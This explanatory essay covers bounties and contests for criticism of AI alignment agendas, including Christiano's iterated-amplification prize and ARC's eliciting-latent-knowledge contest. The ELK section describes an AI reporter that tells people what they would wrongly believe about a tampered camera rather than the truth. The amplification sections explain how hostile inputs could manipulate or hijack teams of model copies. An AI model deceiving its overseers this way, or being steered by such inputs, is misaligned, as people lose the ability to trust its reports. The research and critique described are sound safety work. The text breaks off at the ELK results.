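# Bounties for criticism of AI alignment research agendas

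## What a bounty for criticism is and how one is set up

A criticism bounty is an offer of money to anyone who shows that a claim, proof or research plan has a flaw. Since 2015, some AI alignment researchers have made such offers about their own work. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including in situations that nobody foresaw during training and on tasks where people can no longer check the result.

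### Research agendas and the case for early criticism

A research agenda in this field is a plan that sets out a problem, an approach to it and the subproblems to solve along the way. Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) is a compact example. The problem, in Ruthenis's view, is that the field is not on track to align a very capable AI in time. The approach is to build a model of the world that does not act and is written in symbols people can read, so that they can take the knowledge they need from it. The three subproblems are learning high-level concepts from low-level data, recognising a known concept in unfamiliar data, and sorting raw data so that the learning can start. Ruthenis calls the theory for the first well developed but has only preliminary ideas for the third. The whole agenda might take three to five years.

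Researchers may work on a bad alignment plan for years without any experiment exposing it. Many plans concern systems that do not exist yet, and good results on present systems are limited evidence that a plan will work on future ones. *Learning Theory*, a page from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how a model can score well on its training measure and still act unsafely when, for example, its inputs change or an adversary picks the worst possible prompt. On its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic similarly distinguishes producing outputs that look benign from producing them for the right reason. A researcher can therefore spend two years on the third step of a plan whose first step was flawed, and a critic who finds the flaw in the first month saves nearly all of that time. This argument is weaker for agendas that can be tested quickly.

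### Bounties, contests and the other ways to get criticism

*Bounties & Prizes (active)*, an index page on LessWrong, the web forum where much alignment research appears, defines a bounty as a payment for accomplishing a task, such as supplying useful information or changing someone's mind. These two tasks correspond to two kinds of bounty. An information bounty pays for papers, examples or ideas that help an agenda, whether or not they count against it, while a criticism bounty pays for finding flaws. Ruthenis runs one of each, and in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* (2025) lists three questions about the data-sorting subproblem as targets for the information bounty.

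Either kind can be a standing offer, which pays for each accepted finding, or a contest, which divides prize money among the best entries received by a deadline. The 2018 prize of $10,000 for the best case against one alignment method was a contest.

The sponsor offers the money, and a critic is anyone who submits an objection. A sponsor has cheaper and more familiar ways to find critics. Forum comments are free, but commenters write about whatever interests them and stop when they lose interest. In peer review, an editor picks the readers, who mostly decide whether a finished paper deserves publication, whereas an agenda is usually a plan for papers that nobody has written. A sponsor can also hire a reviewer of known skill by the hour, which guarantees effort but not a discovery. A grant pays a critic for a longer study, also up front.

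A bounty shifts risk from the sponsor, who pays only for a finding, to the critic, who may work for a week and earn nothing. It also lets people compete whom the sponsor would never have thought to hire. But bounties can waste effort. When Emerson Spartz asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for bounty ideas in 2021, offering $1,000 for any that found a funder, one commenter, who would prefer grants in most cases, objected that several people may do the same work for a single reward. The objection has less force for criticism than for building a website, because two readers who check the same proof separately give more assurance than one, though only one of them gets paid.

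### One plan, two sets of terms

Suppose a researcher, Marta, has $1,000 and a plan for AI systems that let people switch them off. In step one she defines a score for every action *a* that the system could take:

score(*a*) = P(shutdown if the system does *a*) − P(shutdown if the system does nothing)

In step two, she proves that a system never obstructs a shutdown if it takes only actions with a score of zero. Step three is a training method that produces such a system.

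Her first draft of the terms covers only the theorem. She will pay $500 to the first person who sends a counterexample and $50 for each gap in the proof, up to ten gaps. A mathematician with no stake in the plan judges the submissions. The offer closes after three months, and everyone who writes in gets a yes or a no with a reason.

Her second draft covers the whole plan. She will pay between $10 and $200 for anything that changes her mind about the plan, with more for bigger changes, until the $1,000 runs out. She decides the payouts, and there is no deadline. She won't pay for problems she already knows about, and she doesn't promise detailed replies.

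Now imagine five objections that readers might send.

| Objection | First terms | Second terms |
|---|---|---|
| Operators may send the shutdown order through the system itself. If it does nothing, the order never arrives, yet doing nothing scores zero by definition. | $500 | $10 to $200, and perhaps near the bottom if Marta sees a quick repair |
| The proof divides by a probability that can be zero. One extra assumption closes the gap. | $50 | Nothing: her view of the plan stays the same |
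| People rarely switch off a system that works well, so good work lowers the chance of shutdown and has a negative score. A system held to zero cannot do good work. | Nothing: the theorem could be true all the same | Up to $200, if she accepts it |
| Training can test the score only in situations that occur in training. | Nothing: the theorem is not about training | Nothing: she knew |
| An older paper defined almost the same score under another name, and its authors gave up on it. | Nothing | Something, if the paper changes her mind; an information bounty could pay either way |

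Under the first terms, half the prize money would go to a counterexample that Marta might answer in an afternoon with a better definition, and none would go to the third objection, which ought to worry her most. Under the second terms, the third objection could win money, but only if she recognises it.

### The choices a sponsor makes

Marta's two drafts differ on nearly every choice a sponsor makes. Claims about how each choice affects critics' behaviour are mostly inferences from the incentives, and real critics may care about things other than the money.

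The **target** is chosen first because it limits everything else. Bounties on LessWrong have ranged from a single question about the language model GPT-3 to ending malaria. An offer on one claim rewards people who attack that claim and ignore its surroundings. An offer on a proof rewards line-by-line reading, including the discovery of gaps that hardly matter, so Marta pays a tenth as much for a gap as for a counterexample. When the target is a whole agenda, a critic can earn money for noticing that the plan solves the wrong problem, but she can also send a paragraph of generalities that would fit any plan, with almost no effort.

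A bounty also needs a **standard of success**. If it pays for counterexamples, a critic can check hers before submitting it and know that it qualifies. She cannot be sure of this under a change-of-mind standard, which pays only for submissions that alter the sponsor's view. That standard keeps the sponsor from paying for correct but irrelevant points, but it also rewards persuasion and familiarity with the sponsor's current beliefs, and it pays nothing for a sound objection that the sponsor fails to understand. A compromise would be to pay for any objection that a competent outsider finds serious and that the plan does not answer.

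That compromise needs an outsider, so the choice of standard is hard to separate from the choice of **judge**. Marta understands her plan better than anyone and works for free, but she is also the target, so a critic has reason to pick objections that she can concede without giving up the plan. As an alternative, Spartz gave the example of a panel of AI safety experts, which would guard against "Goodharting", meaning here entries that satisfy the wording of a bounty but miss its purpose. Panels take time. Marta's mathematician could rule on the shutdown-order counterexample within an hour, but he would have to form an opinion of the whole plan to rule on the objection about good work.

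With **fixed payment**, the critic knows in advance how much she will be paid for a finding that qualifies, but she has a reason to stop at the first one or to report one gap as three. **Graded payment** gives her a reason to dig further and to explain why the flaw matters, but it adds uncertainty about how much she will be paid, because the sponsor sets the amount only after reading her criticism.

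The **size of the pool** caps what the sponsor can lose. It also limits how much work a sensible critic will do, and the chance of winning nothing lowers that limit further. A pool of $1,000 will not pay for a month of a mathematician's time, but it can pay for objections that people already have and have not bothered to write down, which may be worth having for a new agenda. If the pool can run out, critics also have a reason to hurry.

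A deadline concentrates attention into a few weeks and lets the judge compare entries side by side, but it favours people who are free in those weeks. A standing offer, like the one Ruthenis keeps on a profile page, can still pay a reader who thinks of a criticism a year later. However, it gives nobody a reason to start today, and the sponsor has to keep judging entries for as long as the offer is open.

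It matters whether a bounty pays for **known flaws**. If it does, the sponsor pays for the same objection again and again, although ten people raising it is some evidence that the written plan fails to deal with it. If it does not, critics need to know which flaws the sponsor already knows about. Marta's second draft doesn't tell them, so she could honestly tell the person who wrote about training that she had already thought of it, and that person could not check. A published list of known problems would fix this and direct critics towards the parts of the plan that nobody has examined. Public submissions help in the same way, because later critics can read the earlier ones. Spartz took entries privately, assuming that some people would hesitate to share theirs openly, but when a commenter asked about this, Spartz conceded that public entries might be better.

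Last, the sponsor decides how much **reply** to promise. If everyone is promised a reasoned answer, even critics who win no prize get something useful, and critics will write at greater length. But the promise also commits the sponsor to hours of triage, which means sorting submissions to find the few that deserve full study. Without any promise, a careful critic may hesitate to write ten pages that nobody will read. Ruthenis suggests a compromise in which the critic sends a list of one-sentence objections, Ruthenis points out which look new and promising, and the critic expands on those.

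### Knuth's reward cheques

The best-known precedent is the reward that computer scientist Donald Knuth, author of the multi-volume *The Art of Computer Programming*, has paid for more than fifty years to the first person who reports each error in his books. Historical mistakes and misprints count as well as technical errors. The reward is $2.56 because, as Knuth explains in his *Frequently Asked Questions*, 256 pennies make one hexadecimal dollar (256 is written as 100 in base 16). This is a standing offer with a fixed payment, a target that readers can check for themselves, and the author as judge.

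Knuth (2008), in *Recent News*, reported that recipients had cashed only 9 of the first 275 cheques he had sent since the start of 2006. Some of the others were recent and might still have been cashed, but most people evidently preferred to keep a signed cheque from Knuth. Because they also showed the cheques to others, the account numbers became public and criminals used them. After closing three accounts, Knuth switched in 2008 to certificates from the fictional Bank of San Serriffe. The scheme is therefore little evidence of how much criticism a $2.56 payment would attract. Readers wanted the prestige of a cheque from Knuth, which an alignment researcher whom few people have heard of cannot offer.

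Knuth publishes lists of known errors and pays nothing for reports of them. In *My Knuth reward check* (2011), a reader describes studying one volume on holiday to find a mistake. The first apparent mistake was the reader's own confusion, the second was real but already listed, and the third, on page 574, earned the reward.

Even keen readers checked Knuth's work unevenly. He complained in 2008 that he had received no feedback on several of the exercises he had worked hardest on. He doubted that he had got them all right and suspected that readers avoided the hard parts. He therefore asked to hear from anyone who had read a given exercise and its answer carefully and believed it to be entirely correct. Knuth's *Recent News* (2026) repeats the request for a newer set of exercises. With few bounties on research agendas would a sponsor learn that a careful critic had found no flaws, because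 that critic has no reason to write in.

Knuth separated triage from judging for TeX, his typesetting program. TUG, the TeX users' group, asks people to search the lists of known bugs and of behavior mistaken for bugs before reporting anything, and volunteers review the doubtful cases. In *The TeX tuneup of 2021*, Knuth (2021) thanks the experts who filtered the reports for him. Even after this filtering, he faced more than 250 issues, compared with about two dozen seven years earlier.

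Knuth insists on verifying every error report for his books himself, but in *Moratorium* Knuth (2026) writes that readers with large language models now send reports faster than he can read them. He took a random sample and found that the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors that others had already submitted. He will not look at any report sent after 25 November 2026 until he has posted an updated list of known errors for that book. Hackaday's *The CURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) reports that the software project cURL suspended its bug bounty the same year because of a flood of machine-written reports describing flaws that did not exist.

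## The first prizes, 2015–2019, and the case of iterated amplification

### Paying for historical examples

The first bounties connected with AI alignment also drew more entries than their sponsor could check. In August 2015 AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop and affect society, opened two information bounties. Grace (2015) announced them as an experiment in research methods, open to anyone, with rewards of $20 to $500. Hsu shared the terms with readers of *Discover* magazine in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, so the offer also reached people outside the field.

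The larger bounty paid $50 to $500 for an example of a technology suddenly improving much faster than its past trend. AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI might make such a jump on the way to human-level ability, and the history of other technologies could supply a rough base rate. AI Impacts (2015) preferred jumps that were bigger (ideally more than 20 times a normal year's progress), quicker (ideally within a year) and broader (a whole category of software rather than one version of one program). It guessed it would pay about $500 for an example as good as nuclear weapons, which it put at 6,000 years of progress in explosives at the earlier rate. The smaller bounty paid $20 to $100 for an example of someone acting against a risk at least fifteen years away, such as the physicist Leo Szilard's secret nuclear patent of 1934. Entries needed only one sentence and a link.

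Checking an entry took much more work than sending one. For a suspected jump, AI Impacts had to choose a measure of progress, find historical data, estimate the earlier rate and then calculate:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year, a new value of 800 is a jump of 200 ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years. The arithmetic takes a minute, but finding trustworthy data on, for example, cotton gins in the 1740s can take days. In a later reply under her announcement, Grace warned that many submissions had come in and that answers would be slow. She added that a new entry was now more likely to repeat one in the queue that was not yet on the site. People could therefore no longer tell from the list of known examples what AI Impacts had already received.

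AI Impacts closed both offers after 3 November 2016. Three years later, its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reported about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, which had come from the bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, personal messages and searches for steep graphs. Staff had not examined, or not finished examining, about fifty of them. According to a footnote, some bounty submissions were still waiting, and AI Impacts had yet to pay for suggestions that it had recently found to be real jumps. The footnote does not give the number of suggestions that came from the bounty or the total paid out. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project updated until 2020, thanks four people by name, "and others", for answering the bounty. The offer therefore brought in usable material, but these accounts don't show whether it brought in more than the free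 question on Facebook.

The bounty also skewed the evidence people submitted, because it paid for examples of jumps but not of smooth technological improvement. AI Impacts warned that its collection leaned heavily towards jumps. This bias did little harm because AI Impacts mainly wanted to know how easy jumps are to find, and treated its figures as a loose upper limit. It would do more harm to a research agenda whose owner paid only for examples that fit.

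### The AI Alignment Prize

Two years later, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev offered the AI Alignment Prize, funded by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for new ideas about alignment. This was a harder task than finding a historical example. The contest did not ask for criticism in particular, although some winners wrote about ways in which alignment methods fail. It ran for four rounds under similar rules, so it provides a rare series of figures on how many people respond to such an offer.

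The first round went better than the organisers had expected. In *Announcement* (January 2018), Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the prize a success and raised the round's total from the planned $5,000 to $15,000. The later figures, collected in LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, are less encouraging.

| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Winners | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
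| 1 | November–December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January–March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The rounds add up to $60,000, although the same page gives a total of $50,000. Prize money per entry rose from $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, while the number of entries fell by three quarters. Potential entrants could not have known these averages in advance, but the series still does not fit a simple account in which fewer rivals and more money draw people back. Giving entrants more than five months in the last round did not bring in more entries either.

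Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize in *Announcement* (January 2019) because participation had slowed from round to round. In the discussion that followed, Slepnev explained that the prize offered little money or prestige, and that people usually won't work for a chance of money unless the sum is absurdly large. More prestige would help, but the organisers had none to give, and each fall in entries reduced what little the prize had. He said the prize took up time more than anything else. His own main reason for stopping was that he did not enjoy running a project that wasn't growing and had no good ideas for making it grow.

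Tom Everitt, who shared first prize in the second round, agreed about prestige. He wrote under the *Announcement* (2018) of the results that the recognition was more important than the money. But he was already working in the field, and someone paying rent from savings might rank the two differently.

Readers of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's last post suggested another cause, that many newcomers gave up after seeing the polished winning entries. One reader estimated that the early rounds had attracted perhaps thirty people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research. The final list of winners makes this explanation plausible, since Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant shared a first prize for *Embedded Agency*, a whole sequence of posts. Another reader complained that the prize had come to reward work that would have happened anyway. But a researcher said that one essay, which set out a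 whole research agenda, would probably not exist without the prize, or would have come much later, because its author was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem.

A defender of the prize replied that a year was too short a trial. Nobody starts on an idea that takes six months to work out unless they expect a reward at the end, so a sponsor has to promise several rounds in advance and keep the promise. The four rounds didn't test this, because the organisers announced them one at a time. Slepnev's idea was instead to drop the competition and give beginners smaller, steadier rewards. Mowshowitz promised an account of the lessons within a month, but a reader who later looked for it could not find one.

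### How iterated amplification is supposed to work

While the second round was open, Christiano also offered $10,000 of his own money for criticism of his agenda. He thought the AI techniques most likely to become powerful soon were those in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high score, and he expected them to produce unaligned AI by default. He wanted an aligned counterpart to these techniques that worked nearly as well, and his candidate was iterated amplification.

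Take a person, H, and a weak AI model, A₀. In the amplification step, H receives a question that is too big for one person, splits it into parts, gives the parts to copies of A₀ and combines their answers. The person and the copies together form a slow but more capable team, B₀. In the distillation step, a programmer trains a new model, A₁, to give quickly the answers that the team gives slowly. Then H gets copies of A₁ in place of A₀, and the cycle starts again:

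Bᵢ = Amplify(Aᵢ)

Aᵢ₊₁ = Distill(Bᵢ)

Suppose H wants to know whether a 300-page contract is safe to sign, and a copy of A₀ can handle ten pages. H gives ten pages to each of thirty copies, asks them to report any clause that could cost the signer money, and weighs their reports. If the training works, A₁ can handle 300 pages by itself. Thirty copies of A₁ can then handle 9,000 pages, and thirty copies of A₂ can handle 270,000. Christiano (2018), in *Prize for probable problems*, compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by searching a small part of the possible moves, training a network to imitate the result of the search, and using that network to search deeper.

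The case for safety resembles a proof by induction. The starting point is that H is trustworthy. If the copies of Aᵢ are trustworthy, a team of H and those copies should be trustworthy too, and so should a model that imitates the team closely enough. A critic can attack the starting point, the amplification step or the distillation step, or ask what "trustworthy" means.

Christiano's answer to the last question was corrigibility. A corrigible model tries to do what its operator wants. It may guess wrong about what that is, as long as it treats the guess as provisional and does nothing that would be irreversibly bad if the guess were wrong. This requires less than learning human values in full, and an early, weak model could perhaps do it.

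A further problem with the amplification step is that people and models can be manipulated. A long document might contain an argument that talks its reader into something harmful, and a team of thirty copies of a gullible model is no harder to manipulate than a single copy. Security amplification is the attempt to build a team that is harder to manipulate than its members. In meta-execution, one proposed method, each agent sees only a small fragment of the input and holds pointers, which are labels for information it can ask other agents about. If the fragments are small enough, testers can try a large share of those an agent could encounter and check that none corrupts it.

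### Evidence that an approach is doomed

Christiano asked for "the best evidence that my preferred approach to AI safety is doomed". Critics had until 20 April 2018 to post a link under the offer. They could submit work published before the prize was announced, which suited his aim of finding evidence whether or not the prize had prompted it. He would divide at least $10,000 among his favourite one to three contributions, by a process that he left open, and he made "no promise that my decisions will be defensible". He was sponsor, target and judge, a combination that recurs in later contests. He also warned that the contest was not meant to be fair, because he had not yet explained his ideas clearly and even a completely wrong idea can be hard to refute when it is explained unclearly.

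He published a list of ways he thought the plan might fail. Some important parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely but impossible to split up safely. Amplification might need a far deeper theory of thinking, or it might magnify certain errors. Corrigibility might be incoherent, too hard to learn, or lost during the process. It might be impossible to guarantee good behaviour in the worst case, or to oversee a model well enough to tell which of its actions would be catastrophic. Unlike Marta's second draft, the list excluded nothing from payment, and critics could use it to see where a better argument would earn money.

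When readers asked what would count, Christiano gave more specific criteria in the comments. He hoped that the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one, as a share of the total, would fall towards zero as systems grew more complex. An argument that the extra cost would stay at a fixed multiple of the unaligned system's cost, whether one or ten times, would qualify for the prize but would not doom the plan. He would consider the plan doomed if the extra cost grew faster than the cost of the unaligned system. Identifying a clear point beyond which the method stopped scaling would also qualify. These criteria were much easier for a critic to address than the word "doomed", but they were far down the page.

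Christiano's hardest demand was that critics describe a problem, try the plausible repairs and show that they systematically fail. He already knew of many possible problems, so one more was worth little to him without reasons to believe that no repair would fix it.

Wei Dai, who later won a prize in the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize, asked how anyone could show that. A critic might state the problem formally and prove that it has no solution. But the problem had only been stated informally, and someone could always propose another formal version that kept its essence and did have a solution.

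Christiano conceded that he had put it too strongly. He wanted informal reasoning for the informal conclusion that nobody would find a way around the problem, and he doubted that a mathematical proof would convince him by itself, for the reason Wei Dai had given. He compared this to cryptography, where people trust a cipher without having ruled out every conceivable attack. He gave examples of arguments that had already changed his mind. One was from Jessica Taylor, who had examined a way of correcting an idealised method of prediction by giving some hypotheses more weight than others, and had shown that a slightly wrong weight ruins everything. That made him sceptical of every repair of that type. Another was a comment by Wei Dai himself on security amplification. It had cut off some lines of argument and, Christiano wrote, "forced me to lower my overall goals".

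These examples make the demand much more reasonable. Each one rules out a family of repairs by identifying something they all need, and none relies on difficult mathematics. But such arguments usually don't show that the whole plan is doomed, even when they rule out one family after another. The plan's owner decides when enough families have been ruled out, and even after Wei Dai's comment, Christiano believed that the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

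### The winning arguments

The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for a post and the discussion around it. Christiano said they made some points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. This is difficult because security amplification needs small pieces and corrigibility may need large ones.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to draft a letter to her brother about their father's will, without starting a fight. Someone who reads the whole draft can notice that every line is polite but the letter as a whole accuses him of greed. If thirty agents each read one sentence, they may all miss this. They can pass summaries upwards, but they have to know what to include, and people learn that from a lifetime of reading whole letters. People cannot write that knowledge down as a procedure for someone who sees one sentence at a time. If the agents read longer passages instead,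 they can use this skill, but the passages are then also long enough to contain a manipulative argument.

One reply in the discussion was that the system need not contain every human skill. It might learn a small core of reasoning, enough to recognise when it should consult a person and how to do so safely. This would help with a skill such as translation, which the system could leave to a human translator. It helps less with corrigibility, because the judgement that a request needs a closer look is part of what the system was supposed to learn in small pieces. Nobody had split up that judgement or shown that it can't be done. Christiano thought that corrigibility probably made sense and was easy enough to learn, though he called this "far from certain". The argument falls short of the standard he had set because it doesn't rule out every repair, but it does turn a vague worry on his list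 into a task that a defender of the plan would have to carry out.

Eric Langlois won $3,000 for one of the two points in a comment. In that point, which is under 500 words long, Langlois argued that meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning that agents using it can carry out any computer program, given a suitable description of it.

The argument uses the Turing machine, the simplest general model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a marker for the current position, an internal state and a table of rules. At each step the machine reads one symbol, looks up the rule for that symbol and state, writes a symbol and moves one place. Agents in meta-execution can do all of this by using one pointer for the tape and another for the position. The agent carrying out a step sees one symbol and one rule, neither of which could corrupt it, yet together the agents may be running whatever program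 the input's writer chose. Keeping each agent's view small therefore does not, by itself, limit what a hostile input can make the whole team do.

Langlois noted that the method could be Turing complete even if some systems built with it were not. The argument that useful systems probably would be Turing complete rests on experience with computers, where this property has often appeared by accident. On one common type of processor, the instruction that copies data is Turing complete by itself. In return-oriented programming, an attacker who cannot add code to a program takes control by combining pieces of code that are already there. William Saunders added that if designers accept the risk and merely hope that hostile inputs are rare, giving each agent only a small view makes matters worse, because no agent sees enough to notice an attack.

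A system that can run any program does not necessarily run the programs that strangers send it. An ordinary laptop is a general computer, yet it can display a text file without obeying instructions written in it. The attack works only if the system treats the hostile input as instructions. Return-oriented programming can achieve this, but it usually starts from a specific programming error, which designers can look for. So Langlois refuted one simple reason for thinking meta-execution safe, but did not show that a safe version is impossible. Christiano seems to have read it the same way, calling the point an "intuition pump" for why security amplification is likely to be harder than people might think.

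Christiano paid nothing for the second point in the same comment, which asked why amplification was needed at all. Langlois reasoned that if a training method can preserve a person's values from one model to the next, a similar method could presumably put those values directly into a powerful model. A reader answered that the early models are supposed to learn corrigibility, not values. Langlois replied that the argument works just as well with corrigibility. The remaining disagreement was about the size of the step, since it may be possible to copy a property from a strong but slow team into a faster model even if nobody can train a strong model to have that property from scratch. By paying for only one of the comment's two points, Christiano avoided a weakness of contests that judge entries as wholes, in which a bad argument can keep a good one from winning.

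William Saunders, posting as William_S, received the remaining $2,000. Christiano said that the post clearly explained a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme, and he classed it as clarification rather than a new observation. The announcement does not specify the constraint. A likely candidate is the limit on how much each agent may see, since much of the discussion under the offer is about the drawbacks of that limit.

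The usual example was translation. A human translator draws on years of exposure to two languages and cannot explain most of the choices involved, so a team of agents that each see a few words will translate worse than one person. A reader concluded that the scheme could be aligned if it divided tasks finely enough, or could match the best unaligned systems if it did not, but could not do both. Christiano answered that he was trying to match only certain learning techniques, and that imitating human experts was a separate problem. This answer is consistent, but it describes a smaller goal than some readers had assumed, which he acknowledged by saying that he should state the problem more carefully.

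The award to Saunders is unusual among criticism bounties because it paid for explaining to others a weakness that the sponsor already understood. Under Marta's second set of terms, that work would have earned nothing. Paying for it was still sensible, because critics who misunderstand a plan attack the wrong thing, as several people who answered this offer did. One of them based a list of objections on the claim that humans do not really have values, and Christiano had to explain that his scheme does not depend on humans having values.

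### What the offer brought in

Some objections that won no money were at least as precise as the ones that did. One reader considered the chance that an error gets through somewhere in a long chain of models. If pᵢ is the chance that the model at level *i* is confident when it should have asked for help, and the levels fail independently, then

P(at least one such error in *n* levels) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

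If each level has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10% for ten levels and 63% for a hundred. If the chance starts at 1% and halves at each level, the total stays below 2% however long the chain becomes. The plan therefore needs each generation to be much more reliable than the last. The reader added that the models will meet new kinds of questions as they become more capable, and that nobody can train the early models on questions that do not exist yet.

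Christiano replied that the objection partly misdescribed the scheme, since a model that struggles with a question breaks it into simpler parts rather than passing it to a weaker model. But he agreed that the scheme needs a guarantee about inputs that nobody can sample in advance. He had some hope of avoiding irreversible mistakes, but said that this might be "the diciest part of the scheme". He did not explain why this exchange earned no prize when others did, and his terms did not require him to.

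Criticism also came from people who were not after the money. A judge of the AI Alignment Prize declined to compete but still objected that a model's alignment depends on how it decides in extreme situations, where nobody can test it. Christiano answered at some length. The offer had evidently created a place where people expected him to reply, and that may have attracted critics as much as the $10,000 did. Money and recognition did matter to at least one entrant, who told Mowshowitz and Slepnev in the discussion after the AI Alignment Prize closed that such prizes would have been extra motivation to finish and publish write-ups.

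When he announced the awards, Christiano said that the process had helped him clarify his own thinking and shown him where clearer explanations would make his research easier to engage with. This is the sponsor's own account, written when he chose the winners, and in it he mentioned no part of the agenda that he gave up or redesigned as a result. The only objection he credited in the announcement with lowering his goals for the scheme was an earlier comment by Wei Dai, which he had not paid for. Christiano evidently thought the format worth repeating, because he ran a larger contest at the Alignment Research Center in 2022.

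## The contest on eliciting latent knowledge, 2022

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group that Christiano headed, ran a contest in which outsiders submitted proposals and ARC looked for flaws in them. The proposals addressed a problem that ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to report what it knows rather than what a person watching would believe.

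### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with the example of an AI system that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate samples of predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage would get the best rating.

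Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One series of actions might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a film of it playing in front of the camera. Both produce footage of a diamond on its pedestal, so people rate them equally. Extra cameras would help for a time, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a capable enough system could fool those too.

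To predict the footage, the predictor must have inferred that the film would be there, and this inference is its latent knowledge. ARC wanted to add a reporter that would read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious way to train a reporter is to reward it for correct answers in cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would score perfectly. The direct translator finds the predictor's conclusion about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and gives that as its answer.

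| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on the pedestal and the camera works | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a flawless film in front of the camera | No | Yes |

Training can include only cases like those in the first two rows, because nobody can reliably label the third. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it makes the same mistake. A designer also cannot assume that the direct translator is simpler and that training will therefore favour it. The predictor may represent the world in terms that no person uses, for example as billions of particles with no separate entry for a diamond. Translating that into ordinary language could take far more computation than imitating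 a person who looks at a picture.

### Builder and breaker

ARC tested ideas for solving ELK by playing a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a possible world in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The builder may answer that the breaker's world contradicts itself, or that the method would produce an honest reporter there. If neither answer works, the builder has to propose a new method.

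The builder first proposes training on easy cases, but the human simulator is a counterexample. The builder next proposes having a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notice nothing. A reporter that imitates the observers now answers incorrectly and is penalized.

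The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer who checks all hundred. This reporter does well in training but fails when the system later exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows. The builder then suggests using AI assistants to teach people such facts. The breaker describes a world in which training a predictor to exploit a fact takes far fewer resources than teaching it to people, so the assistants fall behind unless they have far more resources.

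The breaker's world only has to be possible, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues accept this strict rule because they fear a method that works on today's models could fail soon after models surpass people, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also expect simple imaginary cases to be quicker to work through than experiments. The failure must still be clear, meaning that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

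The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that this approach may completely miss strategies that depend on the structure of realistic models. It says the approach lets researchers consider many ideas quickly, which also made the game suitable for a contest. An entrant needed no computers or data and could play the builder after reading one long report.

### What an entry had to do

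*Prizes for ELK proposals*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the terms. ARC offered at least $5,000 for an entry that survived every counterexample it had published and so required a new one, even if the entry did not solve the problem. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered sums in between for promising ideas it already knew, and for entries that supplied a new counterexample or clarified the problem in some other way.

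ARC condensed its counterexamples into a list of nine features that a hard case could have. For example, direct translation can be arbitrarily complex, and no later action will reveal the tampering. A proposal had to work in a world with all nine features, or show that some of them were impossible or could not occur together. ARC also gave $11,000 to four people for earlier proposals and expanded the list with counterexamples to those proposals. Entrants therefore knew which objections ARC already had.

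Entrants could also send a rough outline and ask whether it was on the right track. If ARC had time, it would say whether the idea qualified, might qualify with changes, or did not qualify. This spared some people the work of writing up a hopeless idea, though it gave ARC more to read. ARC originally planned to judge entries until the end of January and to stop earlier if it received too many. One reader replied that the possible early stop made it riskier to spread the work over several weeks. The eventual deadline was 15 February.

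The contest would pay everyone who cleared the bar, whereas the AI Alignment Prize divided a fixed purse among the best entries. Entrants therefore did not have to guess how strong the competition was, but ARC committed to paying a total it could not know in advance.

### What the contest could test

The contest tested ARC's claim that it could describe a failure for every training method it had thought of. Each winning entry showed that the published list of failures was incomplete. An entry in which ARC could find no failure would have mattered far more, because it might have been a solution.

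ARC was again both sponsor and judge, but the reversal of roles eased one conflict of interest. Researchers who award a prize for criticism of their own plan have to admit that the plan is weaker than it seemed. ARC wanted somebody to solve ELK, so it had reason to welcome a strong entry. It could still save money by deciding that an old counterexample also defeated a new proposal.

The problem itself got much less scrutiny. An entrant could argue that the nine features were inconsistent, and ARC would pay for some kinds of clarification. But the contest asked for training methods, so a person who believed that there is often no fact about what a predictor "knows", or that the worst case is a poor guide to research, had none to submit. After the results, one reader objected that ARC was wrong to demand a method that works for every possible model. The reader argued that training data always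 fit many models, so any solution has to assume something about the model's structure. ARC's rule excludes such assumptions whenever the breaker can imagine a model that violates them.

More entries would not have settled this disagreement. Every proposal will fail if ELK has no solution in the worst case, but many will also fail if a solution exists and is hard to find. The contest could provide new methods and counterexamples, but ARC still had to decide when to give up or relax the problem.

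### A $20,000 proposal and its counterexample

Sam Marks received $20,000 in the first round, and no single proposal in the contest received more. The award was apparently for the idea of requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly, which the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists under Marks's name.

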